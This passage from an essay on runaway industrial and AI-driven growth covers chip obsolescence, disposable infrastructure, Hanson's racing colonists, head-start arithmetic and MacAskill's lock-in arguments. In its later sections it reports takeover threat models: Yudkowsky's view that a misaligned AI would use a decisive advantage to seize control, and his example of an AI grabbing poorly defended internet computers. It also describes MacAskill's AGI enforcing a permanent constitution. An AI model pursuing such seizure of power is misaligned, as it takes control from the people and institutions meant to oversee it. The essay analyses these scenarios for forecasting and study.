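If the boom ended, the buildings, power stations and grid connections would last longest, but most of the money goes on shorter-lived assets. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that about two-thirds of its capital spending in the previous quarter had gone on short-lived assets, mainly chips. If all four companies divided their spending this way, about $240 billion of this year's total would go on long-lived assets.

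Nobody knows exactly how long AI chips last, because companies have used them on this scale for only a few years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half years. These are accounting choices, and assuming a longer life makes current profits look better.

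Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides some evidence about chip wear. It describes a training run on 16,384 chips in which faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions over 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault each year, although many faults don't destroy the chip.

Most chips lose their value because better ones come along, not because they break. A Google executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. That is encouraging, but the shortage may explain it, since almost any working chip is worth running when chips are scarce.

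How quickly the chips become obsolete therefore depends partly on whether the boom continues. If it stopped, progress in chips would probably slow, so the existing ones would stay competitive for longer. Most would also be new: if the world's AI computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year, an estimate Cunningham and his colleagues cite, about 70% of it would be less than a year old when growth stopped. Later users might get several years of cheap computing from it, and better software could let them do more with it. After that they would need new chips, so the factories that make them are a more important legacy than the chips themselves.

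A trained model's weights never wear out and cost almost nothing to copy, but a better model can make them worthless within a year or two. If progress stopped, the weights would keep their value, provided their owners released them or stayed in business. The people who built the models and data centres would keep their skills for as long as they went on practising them.

Power stations and grid connections seem the most likely to meet all three conditions. Other customers could use the electricity, and without AI, utilities would probably have built less. But a grid connection to a remote site is worth little unless someone else wants to use that site.

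Harford, writing in 2025, reports that Quinn thinks a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks have stayed away from it, as they did in the 1840s. This is less comforting now that borrowing has grown, although bonds aren't the same as bank loans. Harford also reports that Odlyzko doubts railways are a good guide to AI at all, because people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

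### Equipment built to be thrown away

Railways and fibre last because their builders expected to use them for decades. Binder argues that the owners of a very fast-growing economy would have little reason to build things to last that long, and Forethought lists the appeal of cheap, disposable infrastructure as a topic of its interview with him. If he is right, the fastest-growing economies may leave the least behind when their growth ends.

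The reason is that output now is worth more than output later, because the owners can reinvest it. If reinvested output doubles in a time T, a tonne of steel today is worth two tonnes delivered after T. A machine that produces steadily and lasts for a time L therefore provides this share of the value of a machine that lasts forever:

share of value = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

A machine that lasts for five doubling times of the economy provides 97% of the value of one that never wears out. Its owner would pay only about 3% more for the permanent machine, and almost any saving in materials would be worth more than the extra durability. Five doubling times is five years if the economy doubles annually, but only ten weeks if it doubles every two weeks. At 3% growth a year, a machine that lasts five years would provide only 14% of the value of a permanent one, so durability is worth paying for.

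The same reasoning applies to Binder's one-year solar panels. Anyone who inherited them and did nothing would soon have no working panels. This is a strong objection to the idea that a runaway leaves durable equipment, at least for the fastest cases.

The objection is weaker if whoever inherits the factories keeps them running. With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, Binder's system would need about 3% of its output to replace itself every year. Replacing the factories every year as well would add less than half a day to the payback time. Ordinary silicon panels, which last about twenty-five years, need about 4%, so maintaining the disposable system would take no larger a share of its output.

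The main weakness of an economy running on panels that last one year is that it can't survive an interruption. Its mines, recycling plants and factories must keep working through any crisis, because what the boom leaves behind, like atmospheric oxygen, would last only as long as something kept producing it. By contrast, British railway companies could lose most of their market value, and the track would still be there when trade improved.

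Owners who saw the end of the boom coming could also change what they built. As growth slowed, T would rise and longer-lasting equipment would become worth its cost. This change could matter a lot, because nearly all the equipment left by exponential growth dates from the last few doublings. A gradual levelling-off might therefore leave sturdier machines than a sudden stop, which would leave whatever was cheapest to make quickly.

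### Racing colonists and the resources they burn

Hanson's objection is about depleted inputs. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists spreading between the stars. They send out "seeds", each of which tries to land at an unclaimed "oasis", such as a star. A successful seed grows into a colony that later launches its own seeds. The first seed to arrive owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over places no one has reached yet.

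Hanson argues that the frontier selects for speed, whatever the colonists' aims. After enough generations, the leading edge contains only colonists whose ancestors moved as fast as they could sustain, because those who stopped to enjoy a star or saved part of it for later fell behind.

The number of surviving seeds that each colony produces is

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has accumulated, C is the amount needed to launch one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the leading edge, G falls to 1, because if colonies there produced more than one survivor each, some could launch sooner or fly further, accept heavier losses and pull ahead of the rest. Nearly all the growth at each oasis therefore goes into seeds that die on the way.

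Tougher seeds reduce the waste. If only one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, one in a million would survive if the seeds were twice as penetrating. Colonists would therefore devote many resources to toughening seeds, until further toughening no longer saved resources overall.

Competition can thus make settlers use up a region's resources to travel faster, even though none of them wanted speed for its own sake. Later settlers would get whatever was left. As in the argument for a short runaway, the fast phase would still end when it ran out of unclaimed oases, but it would have built mostly seeds, many of them destroyed long before then.

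The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results, though. Hanson predicts that a region the colonists have passed through could contain "vast unused resources". Few colonists would stay, and those who did would be in a hurry to catch up with the front. They would use up the resources that support rapid growth and leave the rest rather than start slow projects to extract everything, much as miners take the richest copper ore first. Latecomers might find plenty of material, but it would be harder to extract.

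Hanson also finds conditions under which colonists shaped by this competition wouldn't launch any seeds until growth at home had slowed. Runaway growth on their home planet would then end before the race to colonize other stars began, and the economy it left behind would supply the first seeds.

The model depends on many generations of competition. *Space races* replies that colonists might travel very long distances in a single flight. Settling a large volume of space would then take few generations, so selection would have less time to work, and the launches would use only limited resources. Colonists who cared about the long term could expand widely and still keep most of each star for other purposes. The reply is serious, but it relies on seeds surviving such long flights, and a few groups could still choose to race.

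Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would probably have to agree on rules before the first launches, because property rights would, in his view, be especially hard to enforce against seeds already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

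## Whether a short runaway can still reshape everything

Hanson's racing colonists would stop when they ran out of unclaimed stars, but by then they would have settled who owned the stars. A runaway can be as short as the resource argument predicts and still determine what follows. The growth could be so large that how long it lasts hardly matters. Whoever starts first could also outgrow everyone else, or people could make irreversible choices during the fast phase.

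### Size

Thirty doublings multiply output by a billion whether they take thirty years or fourteen months. Earlier changes in the speed of growth were also relatively brief, yet they changed nearly everything about how people live. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson points out that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, in each case much less time than the older economy needed to double.

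But a billionfold increase has to start from something small, such as today's few humanoid robots. The world's energy use could double only about eight times before solar panels covered all the land, but that is nearly as many doublings as Hanson counts for the industrial era so far.

How much a replicator produces may be a poor guide to its importance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this from the example of the first living thing in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator. But some copies contained errors, a few of which made them better replicators, and all later life descends from those copies. An observer who knew only stars and rocks might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop.

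Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with this history. If Yudkowsky is right, the walls of the pool limited the first population, but that limit made no difference in the end. But the example applies only to replicators that keep improving, and evolution took billions of years to produce most of the results. It is better evidence that a runaway can start something important than that the fast phase causes the reshaping.

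### A factory that needs no suppliers

People use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has used this loop to leave everyone else behind. In his post *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky suggests that this is because the loop depends on other businesses. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and it can't make its suppliers improve faster.

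A group with mature nanotechnology could have its factories build their own solar cells and take atoms from their surroundings, so each improvement would speed up the group's next one. Yudkowsky compares two machines sent back in time. He doubts that anyone in 1950 could take over the world with a modern computer, because they wouldn't have the chip factories needed to make more. Someone with a nanofactory and a library of designs might manage it, because the nanofactory could copy itself.

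Yudkowsky then imagines a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread around the world in two days, well within that lead. Yudkowsky raises two objections to his own story. Replicators alone wouldn't let the group govern the world, so it would still have to design and debug weapons or surveillance systems. Self-replication also comes in degrees, and a machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts but still need an expensive chip from outside.

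Progress could therefore be gradual. By the time one country had machines that lived off raw materials, others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared feedstock, and nuclear missiles would still deter an attack. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage, mainly because design would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy.

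He was more worried about copied minds coming next. Suppose one state gets working ems a day before its rivals, and nanotechnology has already made computers fast enough to run them at 10,000 times human speed. In the first hour the ems would do over a year's research, which might let them run ten times faster. In the second hour they would then do more than eleven years' research. The state could publish its improvements so that its rivals didn't fall behind, but it would have to trust that nobody else was keeping improvements secret.

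Yudkowsky says he doesn't really believe this scenario, because he expects someone to build a dangerous AI first. He uses it to argue that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own manufacturing and research. The order of inventions also matters, because if ems arrived while computers were still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage.

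A large country with robot factories might come closer to self-sufficiency than any laboratory, because it contains many of its suppliers. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) also thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country.

### Trade and leaks

Hanson thinks futurists exaggerate how independent a group could become. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), parts of which he reposted as a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that people are rich because of a worldwide division of labour. Isolated groups are becoming more capable, but groups that trade are too, and the trading groups remain far ahead. When regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

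He also doubts that control over atoms would be enough. Manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy when he wrote, and manufacturing equipment about 5%. Nanotechnology would directly make only the equipment cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, the factory would have to do its own quality control, waste management and repairs, which would need much better AI than existed then.

The 5% figure understates what cheap equipment could do in a runaway, because it comes from a slow-growing economy that buys little machinery. Binder calculates that machinery's share would be about sixteen times higher in an economy growing as fast as it can. Hanson's point about AI is also weaker here, since the robot-factory scenarios start only after AI has learned to do this work.

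His argument about scale still matters. As a rough rule, the output of a plant that processes bulk materials rises with its volume, while its cost rises with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs only about four times as much, so each tonne costs about half as much to make. Making everything in small local factories loses that saving. Yudkowsky replied that most computers use general-purpose chips, even though specialised ones would be faster and sending data to them would be cheap. He admitted that this proves nothing about manufacturing.

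Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as a few brilliant ideas. Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart couldn't have taken over the world, but he thinks the reason is that computers did too little to make Engelbart's researchers better at improving computers.

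Followers might also keep up because information leaks. Hanson says the best competitor gets further ahead when past wins make future wins easier, and less far ahead when competitors share standards, leak information or buy parts from one another. He thinks information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry than at the origin of life, which would explain why no single group of farmers or manufacturers eliminated the rest.

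But Hanson doesn't deny that self-copying factories could be destabilising. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, describes a series of steps, each of which adds an assumption to the one before:

1. Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones.
3. The plants become small and automated enough to sit in or near people's homes.
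4. They become so cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do.
5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

He considers the later scenarios less likely, but he says that in the last one the first company or army to succeed could gain a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before. If cheap plants already stood idle everywhere, being able to copy one would add little. How suddenly the advantage appeared would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether designs were ready to use.

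### What a head start is worth

Two of those conditions, the copying time and the head start, are enough for a simple calculation. Suppose two groups begin with the same amount of industry and double it at the same rate, but one starts earlier by a time L. If the doubling time is T, the leader's industry is larger by a factor of

ratio = 2^(L/T)

| Doubling time | One-week lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
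|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2 |
| One month | 1.2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| Two weeks | 1.4 | 91 | 67 million |

This may explain why no one country outgrew all the others in the Industrial Revolution. Britain's economy grew by roughly 2% a year in the nineteenth century, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, even a fifty-year head start makes an economy less than three times larger. Leaked information helped followers, as Hanson says, but they also had plenty of time to use it. The Industrial Revolution is therefore weak evidence about a runaway in which the leader doubles many times before anyone responds.

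Groups don't usually begin at the same size. If the leader has a share s of the world's industry, and everyone else stands still until they start growing at the same rate, the leader must have a minimum head start to overtake all of them combined:

lead needed = T × log₂((1 − s) / s)

| Leader's starting share | Lead needed, one-year doublings | Lead needed, two-week doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 months | 3 weeks |
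| 1% | 6.6 years | 13 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 weeks |
| One millionth | 20 years | 40 weeks |

If factories doubled every year, a company with a thousandth of the world's industry would need to keep its rivals out for a decade, which seems very unlikely. A country with a quarter of the world's industry would need to do so for 19 months, which is quite plausible. A slow runaway therefore favours actors who are already large, while a fast one could make a small group dominant.

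Followers might also grow faster than the leader did, because they can copy its designs and avoid its mistakes. If a follower started at the same size but its doubling time were 20% shorter, it would catch up once the leader had been growing for five times its original lead, so a one-year lead would disappear after five years. A leader that doubled annually would have doubled only five times in those five years, but one that doubled every two weeks would have doubled 130 times and hit a physical limit long before the follower caught up.

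The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. Forethought says a nation that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military and economic advantage if the industrial explosion were fast. But no formula gives the ratio at which a lead becomes decisive. Twice as many factories wouldn't let one nuclear power safely disarm another, but a thousand times as many might if the leader could build effective missile defences.

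Whoever gains a decisive advantage may not use it to take control. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't try to rule the world. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he uses Bostrom's term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a dictatorship or a federal world government. But he expects an AI with badly chosen goals to use such an advantage to take control, because controlling everything would serve its goals better than trading.

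### When the leader runs out of inputs

The table's factor of 67 million ignores physical limits. Suppose two equal countries each have enough land to expand their energy supply 333-fold, the increase that Binder's figures allow for the world as a whole. If both double every two weeks, each would reach its limit in 17 weeks. A leader with a one-year head start would finish eight months before the follower began. It would then be 333 times as large as the follower until the follower started growing, and the follower would catch up 17 weeks after that.

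In this case the resource limit helps the followers. The leader could still attack them during the eight months when it was far ahead, but if it left them and their land alone, its advantage would disappear.

Now suppose the two countries draw on a resource that neither owns, such as minerals on the deep seabed, and each keeps what it takes first. If both are still growing when the resource runs out, the leader's share is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. A lead of one doubling gives the leader two-thirds, three doublings give it 89%, and ten give it 99.9%. A larger deposit wouldn't change these shares, because both countries would get the same number of extra doublings. Once the resource is gone, the follower can't grow, so the lead becomes permanent.

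So the same kind of limit can either erase a lead or preserve it, depending on whether the follower can still get the inputs after the leader has stopped growing. We can't tell which will happen just from knowing that copying needs inputs and that inputs are finite.

Hanson lists as one condition that the first to seize a resource gains a further advantage if the resource is worth much more than the effort of taking and defending it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then keep other AIs out of them, whereas any number of people can use a good design.

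Most useful land and many mineral deposits on Earth already have owners, so the leader would often have to buy, rent or conquer them. Buying and renting would spread the gains, so a country with deserts but no robots could become very rich from a runaway in another country if the leader respected its borders.

Almost all of space is still unclaimed. If two groups expand from the same place at the same speed, the one that leaves later finds every star already taken, no matter how slowly the leader's economy is growing by then. A faster ship can overtake a slower one, but the speed of light limits how much faster it can be. If the leader's ships travel at 99% of the speed of light and leave a year early, even a follower travelling at almost the full speed of light would catch them only after 99 light years, so the leader would reach every star within that distance first.

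### Choices that nobody can undo

Some results of a runaway would be permanent without anyone working to maintain them. If nanomachines ate the biosphere, no later government could restore it. Other results would last only because someone kept enforcing them. *Lock-in* usually refers to this second kind, an arrangement that later actors can't easily undo.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events in our lifetimes could have effects of this kind. He thinks defining lock-in as something people "can't undo" is too narrow, because it leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, under which a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply, even if the society itself keeps changing.

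His main example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work people can. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control over the police and army, which by then consist of robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working AIs learn and change, officials reload the original to check that those AIs still follow the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution.

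Rulers could also entrench their values by living indefinitely, editing their own minds so that they could never change their views, or designing citizens to agree with them and be loyal, which would make surveillance unnecessary.

MacAskill also thinks many of the things that used to overturn governments could disappear. Better forecasting would prevent disasters and mistakes. If people had already invented everything worth inventing, no new technology could upset the balance of power. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the Sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star in our galaxy and to other galaxies, so settlement might begin soon after a runaway.

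A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for another forty, so it would not need a permanent arrangement at the outset. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The government has a real chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power keeps shrinking. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each one. It would have about an even chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually, even though the periods keep getting longer. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved with each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

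### Doubts about permanence

The main reason to doubt that a short runaway could have lasting effects is that hardly any deliberate arrangement in history has lasted. Empires collapsed, religions split, and later generations ignored their ancestors' wishes. MacAskill answers that past rulers died and couldn't choose what their successors would value. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in a single slot.

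The comparison makes lock-in seem possible, but it assumes that there is a position that can be taken and held. A constitution enforced by AGI would require AI that reliably keeps its goals, ways of checking that it has, and either a dominant government or an agreement that nobody can break. None of these exists yet. Defence has also never stayed easier than attack permanently. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them.

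Madison and Hamilton are also an awkward example because in 1791 they disagreed about whether the constitution they had both defended allowed Congress to create a national bank. An original AGI would at least give a single answer, but it might have no clear view about situations its designers never imagined. Storing perfect copies of it protects its goals from decay, but doesn't determine how they should be applied in a changed world.

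A runaway makes this problem worse while it lasts. Fast growth brings new weapons, new kinds of mind and new sources of wealth, any of which could overturn an arrangement made at the start. In Hanson's account of growth modes, a faster mode might replace the whole economy within a year or two. Lock-in looks much more plausible at the end of the boom, when growth has slowed and inventions are rarer. So resource limits could help make an arrangement permanent by ending the changes that threaten it.

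That gives the fast phase a more indirect role, since it could decide who is powerful when things settle down, even if the rules they made at the beginning no longer applied. MacAskill allows for this when he suggests that we might expect the future to differ depending on whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, even if the dominant country's government later changed dramatically.

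People would probably try to entrench themselves if they could. As evidence, MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But the example also shows that destroying a tradition can be much easier than preserving one, because the church that destroyed the Cathars lost much of Europe to Protestantism two centuries later.

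MacAskill isn't confident that such lasting effects will occur. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, though that figure is his own judgement. Planning for a lasting effect would be useful only if someone could predict whether it would be good or bad. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's assessment, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but warns that many attempts to improve the far future may have no effect.

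### Concentration, response and ownership

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely one group is to get far ahead of the others. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They agree on much of the rest. Yudkowsky accepted every condition on Hanson's list, including the ones that help followers, and Hanson accepts that a sudden breakthrough could give one group enormous wealth.

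Much of the difference comes from how concentrated they expect progress to be. Yudkowsky described three possibilities. Technology might advance smoothly enough that nobody could take over, even if everyone kept secrets. It might advance steeply enough for a leader to take over, but only if competitors kept their discoveries secret. Or a single discovery might put one competitor so far ahead that it could take over even if everyone had shared their earlier discoveries. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third.

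In the middle case, the outcome depends heavily on what countries expect. Hanson warns that if they believe a race is a total war, they will stop trading and sharing, which makes it more likely that one of them wins outright. He also says governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of going first. That is a good reason not to exaggerate the danger, but it is a weaker reason with two-week doublings than in any race so far, because the value of going first rises steeply with speed.

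The time others have to respond also depends on the doubling time. If factories double every year, they complete half a doubling before a government that takes six months can act. If they double every two weeks, they complete thirteen doublings in that time, enough to go from today's energy use to all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Any response to a runaway that fast would have to be ready before the runaway began, like Freitas's defences against nanomachines.

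Some responses could change who benefits without slowing the leader down. Hanson suggests that competitors could own large shares in one another, so that each would mind less if another won. If outsiders held 20% of a company that ended up owning 99.9% of the seabed's minerals, they would have a claim to nearly a fifth of those minerals. The claim would have value only if the company kept obeying the law after it had outgrown the governments that enforced it.

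The same problem applies to rules about unclaimed resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about who owns materials that a company extracts there. Governments could settle that question before any country gains an overwhelming lead, after which the leader would have much less reason to agree.
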